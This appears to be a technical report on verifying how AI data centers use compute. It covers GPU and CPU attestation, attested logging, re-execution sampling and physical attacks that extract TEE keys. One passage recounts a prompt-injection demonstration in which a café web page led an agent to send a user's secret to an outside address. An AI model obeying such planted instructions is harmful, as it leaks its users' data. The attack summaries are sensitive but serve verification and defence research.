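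3. The inspector checks that both reports give the same source hash and build settings, and that the servers attest to the finished program's hash.

Imamura's prototype produces only the auditor's report. It checks the syntax of a Python script and scans it for common security flaws. Finding a training routine deliberately hidden in a serving program would be far harder. The design also allows AI systems to review the code. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in AI auditors because the two sides can wipe an AI's memory afterwards. In 2025, however, they were unsure when AI agents would be reliable enough.

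The operator could run many audits and show the inspector only the favourable ones, so Imamura wants the party relying on the reports to specify the tests. An audit of the source code also does not cover libraries that the program loads from the server at run time, so these need their own measurements. The method can also cover model weights. A publicly known server program hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to its attestation, while an auditor with a GPU certifies how the same weights scored on a safety test.

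With escrow, the operator gives a neutral custodian a sealed copy of the source code, and the inspector receives a hash of the code. This costs little and keeps the code private unless a dispute arises. But the operator could deposit harmless code and run something else, so escrow works only with a reproducible or attested build that links the deposit to the running program.

A joint build avoids relying on a TEE that one side's companies made. Both sides bring source code and a compiler into a closed room, build the program on equipment they have both inspected, and take out only the hash and the agreed findings. Baker and colleagues' proposal for simulating a chip's start-up follows the same principle. The inspector's staff may remember some of what they read, so a joint build suits a script of a few thousand lines better than a company's entire codebase.

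If the operator is a state, the joint build looks like the safest choice for the most sensitive code, and attested builds are more practical for frequent updates. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the builder and auditor, since an owner with physical access might extract the builder's and auditor's signing keys. Reproducible builds also help when the TEE's maker discovers a flaw and revokes the old reports, because the operator then has to build the program again. If the build is reproducible, the hash stays the same and only the report needs replacing. Otherwise the hash may change, and all 1,000 servers would then have to install the new file.

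## What does GPU attestation reveal about a running workload?

The evidence described so far comes from each server's main processor and TPM, but the GPUs do nearly all of the June job's computing. NVIDIA's data center GPUs have been able to sign their own attestation reports since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. These reports are part of a feature called confidential computing, which lets customers use a rented machine while hiding their data from its owner. The next generation, Blackwell, also has this feature.

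NVIDIA has published little about how the feature works inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from NVIDIA's patents, the public parts of its code, and the messages between an H100 and its driver.

### From a fused key to a signed report

NVIDIA burns a unique device key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of the firmware, much as DICE does in smaller chips. It uses the device key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

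A verifier then checks the GPU much as it checks a TPM's quote. It collects a chain of five certificates linking the attestation key to NVIDIA. It replaces the top certificate with its own copy, in case a modified driver supplied a false one, and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The signed report holds 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored with the GPU. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions.

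NVIDIA also runs a service that checks attestation reports and returns a signed result. An inspector can run the checks on a separate computer instead, but the certificates and reference values still come from NVIDIA.

The GPU and its driver also agree on a shared secret, using the SPDM messages that other server components use for attestation. They derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can't read the protected memory of the main processor, so each side encrypts its data and leaves it in a shared buffer for the other to collect. A firewall blocks the rest of the server from the GPU's protected memory and from most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions on an H100, 99.78 percent returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain what these are for.

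The "driver" measurements in the attestation report are misleadingly named. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, they cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself. A user in the thread reports that the check still passed with a modified GPU driver. An inspector therefore needs the server's own measurements to know which driver ran.

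### The contents of the report

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the check can return. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, they are identical for single Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. An inspector could use them as follows:

| Result | Use for the inspector |
|---|---|
| Hardware model and unique identifier | Compare the GPU with the facility's inventory |
| Status of the certificates and signature | Confirm that it is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with a valid key |
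| Nonce match | Confirm that the report is recent |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Look for versions with known security holes |
| Match between measurements and reference values | Detect unapproved firmware or settings |
| Secure boot and debugging status | Detect a GPU with weakened protection |
| Links to NVLink switches (optional) | See which switches connect to the GPU |

No entry identifies a model, script or GPU kernel, shows whether the GPU was used for training or inference, or gives the number of operations it performed. If the operator spent June training instead of serving, all 8,000 GPUs could return the same results, apart from values that change with every request, such as the nonce.

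The unique identifiers are still useful for compute accounting. If 8,000 reports carry 8,000 different identifiers, the operator can't have passed off one GPU as several. But a GPU that the operator never connects produces no report, so the inspector also has to count the chips in the building.

The list also has no counterpart to the TPM's reset count. Confidential mode is a setting that takes effect when the GPU resets, so an operator could turn it off and back on between two checks, and two valid GPU reports would not show that it had been off. As one remedy, the approved software could hold the password that Baker and colleagues suggest keeping only in working memory, and erase it whenever the protected session with a GPU ended.

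NVIDIA's chips do collect more informative figures. According to a RAND analysis cited in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already counts mathematical operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links. An inspector could compare the operation count with what the declared job should need. However, these counters are not among the results in NVIDIA's list. Ansari also considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator, because firmware interfaces can reach them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

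### The main processor's report

Evidence about the job's software has to come from the main processor. NVIDIA's confidential computing works only with a confidential virtual machine, which Intel provides as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. As with confidential containers, it also signs a report on the software loaded at launch, and that software then checks the container.

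For the June job, each of the 1,000 servers might run one virtual machine with all eight of its GPUs. The two kinds of report would then answer different questions:

| Question | Processor's report | GPUs' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Which operating system and GPU driver ran? | Yes, through the launch measurement | No |
| Which container and settings did the job use? | Yes, if the measured software checks or records them | No |
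| Are these genuine GPUs with approved firmware? | No | Yes |
| Did the job train a model? | Only if the approved software rules it out | No |

Intel offers a service that checks the processor's evidence itself, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, and issues one signed token with both results. Intel calls this the preferred method and says that GPU attestation alone is not a complete solution. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the June facility would need at least 1,000 requests for a full check. Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff are drafting a common format for such results on Microsoft's cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*).

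The processor and the GPU sign with different keys, so two valid reports in one token don't by themselves show that both came from the same server. A dishonest virtual machine could pass on a report from a GPU elsewhere, as in Parno's cuckoo attack. The inspector relies on the measured driver to request the report from the GPU it uses. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, since the virtual machine holds the code and data and fully controls the GPU's configuration. Researchers have found several ways to attack both Intel's and AMD's protections for virtual machines.

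### Several GPUs in one server

A large model needs more than one GPU. The first confidential computing software for Hopper allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, but NVIDIA later added a mode that gives one virtual machine all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Attestation in this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches. To maintain speed, the mode doesn't encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. Ansari's April 2026 survey says that confidential computing doesn't yet support work across several GPUs, but it relies on an earlier report.

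Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic too, and two later papers tested it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran serving and training jobs on eight B200 GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, used a server with eight B300 GPUs, which its owner can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran two virtual machines at once, each with two GPUs, and each could see only its own pair. Within a pair, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. A software fault kept Yin and Wang from testing workloads on all eight.

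Fabric Manager is a program that runs on the host, outside the virtual machines. It divides up the GPUs and sets the switches' routing tables, which determine where NVLink traffic can go. A virtual machine can check that the connections look healthy, but its attestation evidence doesn't cover Fabric Manager or its configuration, or the routing tables.

A cloud customer must therefore trust the host to route the data correctly, and an inspector has weaker evidence about which GPUs worked together. If the operator declares four separate serving jobs on two GPUs each, the claim that the groups were separate depends partly on a program the operator controls. Encryption should limit what a wrong route can expose, but it doesn't give the inspector a signed map of the connections. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can attest to it.

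### Clusters of thousands

The June job runs on 1,000 servers, and neither paper includes measurements of confidential traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that this traffic would probably be slow because confidential mode blocks network cards from reading and writing GPU memory directly, as they normally do in large clusters. The data instead has to pass through the main processors at both ends, using the encrypted path between processor and GPU, which carried about 10 gigabytes per second in their tests. A network card rated at 400 gigabits per second, a common speed in training clusters, can carry 50 gigabytes per second.

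This limit would affect training more than serving. If the served model fits in one server, most of the traffic to other machines is prompts and answers, which are small. A training run across 1,000 servers exchanges far more data, so it might lose much of its speed. An agreement that required confidential mode would therefore make the largest training runs harder for now, as a side effect. A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually remove this limit by allowing both the GPU and the network card to join the virtual machine's protected area.

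VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the start of 2026, as the first system with confidential computing across a whole rack, including its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and NVLink connections. The June job would need 112 such racks, and traffic between them would still cross a network.

Besides the speed problem, none of these reports describes a whole cluster. The inspector would have to assemble that description from 8,000 GPU reports, 1,000 processor reports and a physical inventory. The optional list of switch links covers only NVLink, so a GPU's report doesn't show which other servers the GPU exchanged data with. Ansari still rates workload attestation on AI chips as needing research before governments could rely on it.

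An agreement would also have to cover chips from other makers. AMD provides virtual machines that work with NVIDIA's GPUs and has specified an extension called SEV-TIO, which lets a virtual machine give a device it trusts direct access to the virtual machine's memory. Google rents out confidential virtual machines with H100s and has announced a service that runs its own models on its TPU chips inside protected enclaves. Huawei researchers have described a confidential mode for the company's Ascend chips. An inspector would need to examine each maker's reports separately, because they may not contain the same information as NVIDIA's.

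### The cost in speed

NVIDIA claims that inference in confidential mode can reach up to 98 percent of normal performance. The two Blackwell papers show that the cost depends heavily on the software and the job. Both compared runs with the mode on and off:

| Hardware | Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | Matrix multiplication | 0.2% lower speed |
| B300 | Serving Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 13% lower throughput |
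| B300 | Serving two mixture-of-experts models, default settings | 25–28% lower throughput |
| One B200 | Serving Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34–39% lower throughput |
| One B200 | Serving Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Under 1% in the main test |
| Four B200s | Serving MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | About 1.5% lower throughput |
| Eight B200s | Serving MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | About 3% lower throughput |
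| Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 13% more time, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |
| Eight B200s | Training a mixture-of-experts model | 11% more time |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word it produces. Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main test of MiniMax-M2.7 five times in each mode.

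The GPUs calculate almost as fast as usual in confidential mode, and the slowdown comes from moving data and commands. On the B300, the sustained transfer rate from the main processor to the GPU fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Serving software also makes many small transfers and normally does other work while it waits for them, but confidential mode largely prevents this overlap. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing one scheduling setting recovered 57 percent of the lost performance. In training, the GPUs must constantly exchange results, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting those exchanges.

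For the June job, a 3 percent loss would be about 173,000 GPU-hours, and a 35 percent loss about two million. An operator would probably accept the smaller loss more readily, so an agreement should allow time to adapt the software.

The mode also affects power use, so an inspector who compares electricity readings with declared work needs to know whether it was on. In one of Asad and Grunseid's serving tests with unmodified software, turning the mode on reduced power use from 687 to 543 watts per GPU because the GPU spent more time waiting.

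### A feature built to keep others out

Confidential computing is designed to protect a customer from a cloud company the customer doesn't trust. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the server's firmware, its operating system and the cables between its parts, while the customer's virtual machine is trusted. In the June facility, the operator owns the servers and also writes the software in the virtual machine, so it is both the potential attacker and the protected customer. The inspector wants to know what the virtual machine is doing, but confidential computing hides this from outsiders, including the inspector.

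An inspector might want a list of the GPU kernels that a job ran, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode deliberately disables the tools for tracing them because a trace could leak protected data. Someone monitoring the connection between the processor and the GPU would see mostly encrypted data. However, Gu and colleagues found some unencrypted details, such as command headers, and timing patterns that could reveal the size of a transfer. An inspector might learn something from these leaks, but Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA as security problems and recommended fixes, so an agreement shouldn't rely on them.

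The usual way to enforce attestation doesn't suit the June facility either. NVIDIA's documentation describes how a cloud customer can withhold a secret, such as the key to an encrypted container image, until the rented machine passes the checks. But the operator of the June facility already has the container and the model, so it can run them without a key from anyone else. It can also leave confidential mode off. The agreement would have to require confidential mode and treat any GPU time without a report as unexplained.

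With such a rule, the same protection could help the inspector. The inspector would examine and approve the virtual machine's software in advance, and the operator would agree to run nothing else on the declared GPUs. The operator, despite owning the servers, could not then change the running software undetected without breaking the hardware's protection. The approved software would have to prevent the operator's administrators from logging in and starting other programs. It would also have to record whatever the inspector needs to know about the job, because little of that is visible from outside the virtual machine.

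## Does attested logging software make the records true?

Attestation can show that an unmodified logger ran, but not that the information it received was true. Even if both sides have read the source code of the logger in each server's approved virtual machine, an administrator could set the June job's type to "inference" when the job will train a model. The logger would then record "inference" and sign the new log head.

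A record is intact if nobody has altered it since the logger wrote it, and true if it matches what the machines did. An attested logger makes it much easier to get intact records, but it helps make them true only where it can observe something directly instead of relying on the operator.

### Where each field comes from

The fields of the June record fall into three groups:

| Source | Examples | What the inspector can believe |
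|---|---|---|
| Typed by a user | Job name, account, the type "inference" | Someone entered this text before the log head that covers it |
| Reported by software the operator controls | Start and end times, list of machines, number of GPUs, energy used | The scheduler sent these values to the logger |
| Read or computed by the attested logger | GPU identifiers, hash of the container image, the TPM's reset count | The values are correct if the hardware and its firmware are honest |

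Shiina and colleagues' system logs each message an AI agent sends to an outside service. Each entry holds the message's exact contents, its recipient and a stated reason. The software refuses to send a message if the contents or recipient differ from the entry, but it can't check the reason. In a demonstration, a user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction, and the agent sent the secret to an outside address. The log held the full request, including the secret, so the user could discover the leak. The stated reason, "execute the model-selected external tool", was accurate but unhelpful.

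An agreement can make some fields more reliable by changing their source. The measured agent on each server could record when it started the container, replacing the scheduler's start time, and signed GPU identifiers could replace the scheduler's GPU count. But no instrument measures a calculation's purpose, so the inspector has to judge from the code and data whether a job was inference. Hardware readings can also mislead. Baker and colleagues note that a record of GPU time is reliable only if someone can detect or prevent overclocking, which lets a chip do more work per hour.

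### How to build an attested logger

Howard, Alder and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Consortium Framework*, describe Microsoft's open-source framework for services shared by parties who don't trust each other or the owner of the servers. A log built on it works like this:

1. Several servers, called nodes, each run the logging program in a TEE. One of them, the primary, takes new entries.
2. The primary adds each entry to a Merkle tree and sends copies to the other nodes.
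3. At intervals, it signs the root of the tree and adds the signature to the log as a separate entry.
4. When a majority of the nodes hold that signature, it and all earlier entries count as committed.

Anyone can then request a receipt, which combines an inclusion proof with the signed root. With *n* nodes, the log keeps working if up to ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ of them crash, so a five-node log can survive two crashes.

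An entry can still be lost before the nodes commit it. The primary normally replies as soon as it has processed an entry, and if it then crashes, its replacement discards everything after the last signature. The scheduler's agent should therefore wait for the commit before starting a job. Shiina and colleagues built their log on this framework, made it wait for the commit, and added a signature after every entry. Their three nodes committed about 880 entries a second, which is plenty for hourly job records but slightly too slow for each of the 1,000 servers to log a separate status entry every second.

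The framework also separates the party that runs the nodes from the parties that decide which software those nodes may run. Members vote on the hashes of permitted programs, by simple majority unless they agree otherwise. The log records every proposal and vote unencrypted. In the June facility, the operator could run the nodes while the inspector's side could veto new versions of the logger.

### Returning to an older log

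A TEE protects the logger's memory, but the log is stored on the operator's disks. Suppose the operator copies the log on 31 May, lets job 42 run, then cuts the power on 1 July and restores the copy. Every signature in the copy is genuine, so a logger that simply resumed from disk would continue from 31 May with no record of the job. Engineers call this a rollback attack.

In the framework that Howard and colleagues describe, a crashed node can't resume from its own disk. It has to rejoin as a new node, with a new identity, and catch up from the other nodes. If the operator stops most of the nodes at once, the rest can't commit anything. Members can then vote to restart the service from a single copy of the log, even an old one, but the restarted service has a new key. Anyone who checks a receipt can see that a recovery took place and that entries may be missing. A power failure would look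 the same as a deliberate shutdown, so the inspector should compare the restored log with the last head that the witnesses signed.

Nimble (Angel et al., 2023) protects programs that already keep their data in an ordinary cloud service. It keeps a separate log of updates, copied across several TEEs, which reveals when the service returns old data. Nimble can group updates to save time, but *Rollbaccine* (2025), which presents a competing system, points out that this leaves periods in which a rollback would go undetected. When Nimble's grouping was turned off, the competing system was 208 times faster than Nimble in a test of file operations. Speed matters less for scheduler records, so the June facility could log each one separately.

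Operators sometimes have good reasons to restore an older state, for example after a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a system that permits authorised rollbacks and records each one in a tamper-evident trail. In tests, it added less than a second to simple software builds and under 5 percent to the build time of complex ones. An agreement could use the same approach for the scheduler's database, so that restoring a backup doesn't erase the history of what it replaced.

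An operator could also hide records by running two copies of the approved logger. Both would pass attestation, but the June servers could write to one while the inspector reads the other. Shiina and colleagues prevent this by having each log create its own key pair at the start. The program that submits entries is tied to one log's public key and reports that key when attested, so a reader can check that the program writes to the log being read. The log also numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number together with the reader's nonce, so a reader can detect a missing entry, such as number 311 when the latest is 720.

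The operator might respond to a request by claiming that the log is unavailable. *Aquareum* (Homoliak and Szalachowski, 2020) lets the client post the request on a public blockchain. The operator then has to pass it to a TEE, which publishes proof that it handled the request. If no proof appears, everyone can see that the operator hasn't answered.

These designs all depend on the TEE, which a state running its own facility may be able to break. They also assume correct software. Howard and colleagues assume that the application on top of their framework works as intended, and Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator can't copy or roll back the log's protected memory. Someone must also make sure that every job reaches the log. Even an exact copy of the data may be uninformative, because an operator could log encrypted text that only it can read. Shiina and colleagues assume that a company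 would avoid this for fear of later scrutiny, but that fear would deter a state less.

### Certificates for whole jobs

Baker and colleagues propose going further and having protected software check the word "inference" before anyone relies on it. For the June job, their workload certificate would work as follows:

1. **Declaration.** When the operator loads the job, it states in an agreed format whether the job is training or inference. It also states which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. It declares the code by loading it.
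2. **Checking the declaration.** Secure boot ensures that approved system software is present. This software examines the code, the data in use, or both. In training, for example, the GPUs repeatedly combine their results to update the weights.
3. **Checking compliance.** The software tests whether the model, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a passing result on a safety test.
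4. **Certificate.** The software signs the results. It can also sign a log of the relevant data, which the inspector tests later in a protected environment.

The software has to examine what happens inside the cluster, not just what enters and leaves it. Otherwise, the operator could hide new weights in output that looks like chat answers, or generate training data inside the cluster.

An operator could also run a forbidden job, receive an accurate certificate and delete it. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reveal this:

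- The chips keep a count of certificates that can only increase. If the signed count is 214 and the operator hands over 213, one is missing.
- The chips keep the certificates in working memory, and the operator proves that the power never went off.
- Each certificate states how many GPU-hours the job took, so a missing certificate leaves a gap in the total.
- The chips limit their own functions unless they regularly receive confirmation that someone has received their certificates.

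Developers have already released a limited version of such certificates as open-source software. No one has yet solved the problem of checking the declaration, because the operator can disguise both the code and where it keeps weights and data. If the software checks only for the usual signs of training, an unusual training program could receive a genuine certificate for inference. Baker and colleagues also want thoroughly vetted open designs for the hardware features involved, which the makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt.

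### Running parts of the job again

Re-execution gives the inspector evidence from outside the operator's machines. For the June job, the inspector would pick some of the logged prompts, run the declared model on them on trusted hardware, and compare the answers with the logged ones. If the operator had declared an approved training run, the inspector would start from one saved version of the weights, repeat the training up to the next saved version, and compare the resulting weights with it.

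A match shows that the declared program produces the declared result. It doesn't show that the operator ran the program in June, because there may be a cheaper way to get the same result. Baker and colleagues describe several such tricks:

| Trick | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Declare the same prompts many times but compute the answers once | Limit duplicates |
| Declare a program full of useless calculations and skip them | Examine the code for unused work |
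| Design a model whose answers a cheaper calculation can predict | Require the intermediate results as well |
| Hide finished weights in the "training data" and have the program copy them | Restrict the form of the training code |

For the last trick, they suggest that the training code must fit this pattern:

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

W_i is the weights at step *i*, and each g is a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's results on a batch of data. The update rule *u* takes only the gradients as input. The inspector runs *u* in isolation from the training data, so that *u* can't copy weights hidden there. The inspector also checks the gradients with an independent program. The operator would have to hide its trick in the rest of the code, so the inspector has less to search. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such defences rest on rules of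 thumb and limited experiments, so someone may find an attack that beats them.

The comparison also requires the computation to be repeatable. GPUs can give slightly different results for the same input, depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time. Baker and colleagues think operators can control this variation for inference with little overhead. Shiina and colleagues provide some support, although they were measuring speed. They ran 723 agent tasks twice, with random word choice turned off and a setting that stops other requests from affecting the results. The model's requests to outside tools and its final answers matched in every pair of runs. The experiment used one model on one GPU, handling one task at a time, so a busy cluster would be a harder test.

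### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector picks one at random. The chance that it is true is 1 − *p*. If the inspector makes *k* independent picks, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *p*)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

D = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give an example in which 0.1 percent of the records are false and the inspector checks 3,200:

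D = 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 1 − 0.041 ≈ 96 percent

If the June log has one record per GPU-hour, 0.1 percent of the records covers 5,760 GPU-hours, or about 43 minutes of the whole cluster's time. Rerunning 3,200 GPU-hours would take 50 hours on 64 trusted GPUs of the same type. Larger violations need far fewer checks. If the operator had used a tenth of the job's GPU-hours for training, 30 samples would give the same 96 percent chance of detection.

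The result depends on the following assumptions:

- **The samples are random.** The operator must commit to all records before the inspector chooses, and must not be able to predict the choice. The inspector should also sample by GPU-hour instead of by job. If one enormous false job sits among 9,999 small honest ones, only 0.01 percent of the jobs are false, and 3,200 picks have just a 27 percent chance of finding it.
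- **The computation is repeatable.** If one honest record in a thousand fails to match, 3,200 checks will produce about three false alarms, even though the operator did nothing wrong.
- **The test recognises a false record.** If it does so only with probability *q*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)^k. With *q* = 10 percent, the chance of detection falls from 96 to 27 percent.

Recognition is the weakest of these assumptions. A forgery method that passes the test once will probably pass it every time, so *q* may be close to zero for every sample, and a larger *k* won't help. Cankaya and colleagues leave the re-execution to other researchers.

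Sampling also works poorly when the records are false in very few places. Baker and colleagues describe an operator that joins parts of different training runs and presents them as one run. The records are false only at the joins, so random checks would almost certainly miss them. To find the joins, Baker and colleagues recommend checking every segment with tests that need little compute.

### Do the declared hours add up?

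Re-execution can test only the jobs that the operator declares. To look for undeclared ones, the inspector relies on compute accounting, which subtracts the declared GPU-hours from the facility's total. The inspector shouldn't simply accept the serving job's 5.76 million GPU-hours from the log. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating it from the verified work:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × utilisation)

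Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into calculations the job needs. Suppose each GPU can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and the inspector assumes 40 percent utilisation. If the prompts and answers required about 4.15 × 10²⁴ operations, that work accounts for 2.88 million GPU-hours, half of what the operator declared.

The other half might have gone into secret training, or the serving software might have run at 20 percent utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. They suggest that the inspector assume the operator is efficient, since assuming low utilisation would leave room for hidden work. An honest operator with slow software would then fail the check, so they also suggest helping such operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. The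 inspector also needs an independent count of the chips and the hours they were active, for example from electricity meters.

An operator can inflate the declared operations with duplicate prompts and useless calculations, so this comparison depends on re-execution and code checks to find them. The comparison also makes re-execution more convincing, because an operator that used its GPU-hours for training has fewer left to produce the declared answers.

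The remaining error matters more as time passes. If the inspector can account for the facility's 7.2 million monthly GPU-hours only to within 10 percent, the operator could hide 720,000 of them each month. Over eight months, the hidden hours would add up to 5.76 million, as many as the whole June job used.

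## How well do TPMs and trusted execution environments withstand physical attack?

TPM quotes, processor and GPU reports, and the signed certificates for whole jobs depend on private keys stored in chips, which in the June facility are in the operator's building. Someone who extracts a key can produce a validly signed report for software that never ran. Researchers have extracted such keys repeatedly since 2010, lately with equipment a hobbyist could afford. These researchers had small budgets, and a state would keep its results secret, so the public record probably understates what a state could do.

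### Attacks on TPMs

In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a chip security specialist, announced that he had dissected a TPM made by Infineon and read the secrets inside. The work took about six months and required laboratory equipment. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, but that few people had the skill for it. The rarity of that skill may reassure a laptop owner, but it offers less protection against a state, which can hire the people who have it.

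A cheaper attack leaves the chip intact. A separate TPM communicates with the main processor over wires on the circuit board, and for years most of this traffic was unencrypted. In 2019 a researcher recovered a laptop's disk encryption key by reading these wires with a device that cost a few tens of dollars. The attestation key never crosses the wires, but someone who can alter the traffic can send the TPM false measurements. Newer versions of Linux can encrypt and authenticate their traffic with the TPM. This protects an honest owner from a thief, but the June operator also controls the software that sends the measurements.

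In the TPM-FAIL attack, published in 2020, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues calculated private keys using only many measurements of how long TPMs took to sign. The signing time varied slightly with secret values in both Intel's firmware TPM and a certified STMicroelectronics chip. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that this attack undermines the core of TPM attestation without physical access. Both manufacturers fixed the flaw.

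A firmware TPM runs inside the main processor, so it has no exposed wires, but a well-timed disturbance in the power supply can make the processor skip a check. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recount how Buhren and colleagues used such faults in 2021 to run unapproved firmware on AMD's secure processor, the small computer inside AMD's chips that signs attestation reports. Buhren's team could extract root keys from Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips. In 2023, Jacob, Werling and colleagues used similar faults to obtain the secrets held by AMD's firmware TPMs in consumer processors. The attack took two to three hours with the machine and about $200 worth of equipment. An update can't rewrite code permanently fixed in a chip, so machines already in use stay exposed to this kind of fault.

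### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

TEEs on servers have a different weak point, the connection between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory modules, which plug into slots on the circuit board. An attacker can place a small device, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to observe or alter what passes through.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed in 2020 that an attacker monitoring the memory bus could see which memory addresses a protected program used, though not the data itself. The paper put the cost of the setup at around $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out such an attack.

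The 2024 BadRAM attack cost about $10. Processors relied on each memory module to report its own size. A module that reported a false size could make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, letting an attacker reach protected data through the second address. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) reports that one-time access to a module was enough to break the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses, which Intel's TDX and the server version of Intel's older SGX technology also have.

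In 2025 De Meulemeester and others got around the check with Battering RAM, an interposer that creates the duplicate addresses only after the machine has started. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, puts its cost at less than 50 euros. Battering RAM broke both SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. Intel says that an integrity setting on its newer server processors adds protection against duplicate-address attacks.

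The WireTap attack, also from 2025, only listened. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted an SGX attestation key with an interposer built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They exploited the way servers encrypt memory, which one can write as

C = E_K(a, m)

Here *m* is the data, *a* its address in memory, *K* the secret key and *C* the encrypted result. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same *C* crosses the wires twice. An observer who doesn't know *K* can still see that the value has repeated. If the location can hold only a few values, the observer can work out which *C* stands for which value. A signing program handles its private key in small pieces with few possible values, so the repetitions can reveal that private key.

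SGX on personal computers used to prevent this by varying the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Makers gave up this stronger encryption in the server design so that it could support up to a terabyte.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, much of the WireTap team extended the attack to DDR5 memory, which the newest servers use. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple hand tools, and called the $170,000 figure vastly overestimated. The attack also required control of the server's operating system, which a data center's operator already has. The researchers' equipment could observe only one of the server's 16 memory channels.

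Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor, using what leaked during one signing operation. Intel certifies this key for each machine, and it in turn certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. The machine had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier had no reason to doubt it. With the stolen key, the researchers could create their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked, without running a TEE. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 as platforms the research covers.

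The attack obtained less from AMD's Zen 5 processors, because AMD doesn't keep its attestation key in main memory. But it did extract signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the host's software didn't prevent this, because the attack used a device attached to the memory wires. This also matters to an inspector, because an attested logger keeps its signing key in memory. An operator who copied that key could sign false log heads without forging an attestation report.

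The demonstration with NVIDIA's GPUs is the most relevant to the June job. Confidential computing on a GPU relies on a report from the main processor to show which software controls the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged that report and passed off a GPU report from a different computer as their own, without needing to extract a key from a GPU. They ran a language model's front end outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

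The June operator could run training software in an unapproved virtual machine, connect it to the declared GPUs in confidential mode, and forge only the processor's report. All 8,000 GPU reports would be genuine and carry the right identifiers, so the operator wouldn't need to borrow one.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said the research didn't change its earlier statement, which also puts such attacks out of scope. NVIDIA told reporters that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside a lab.

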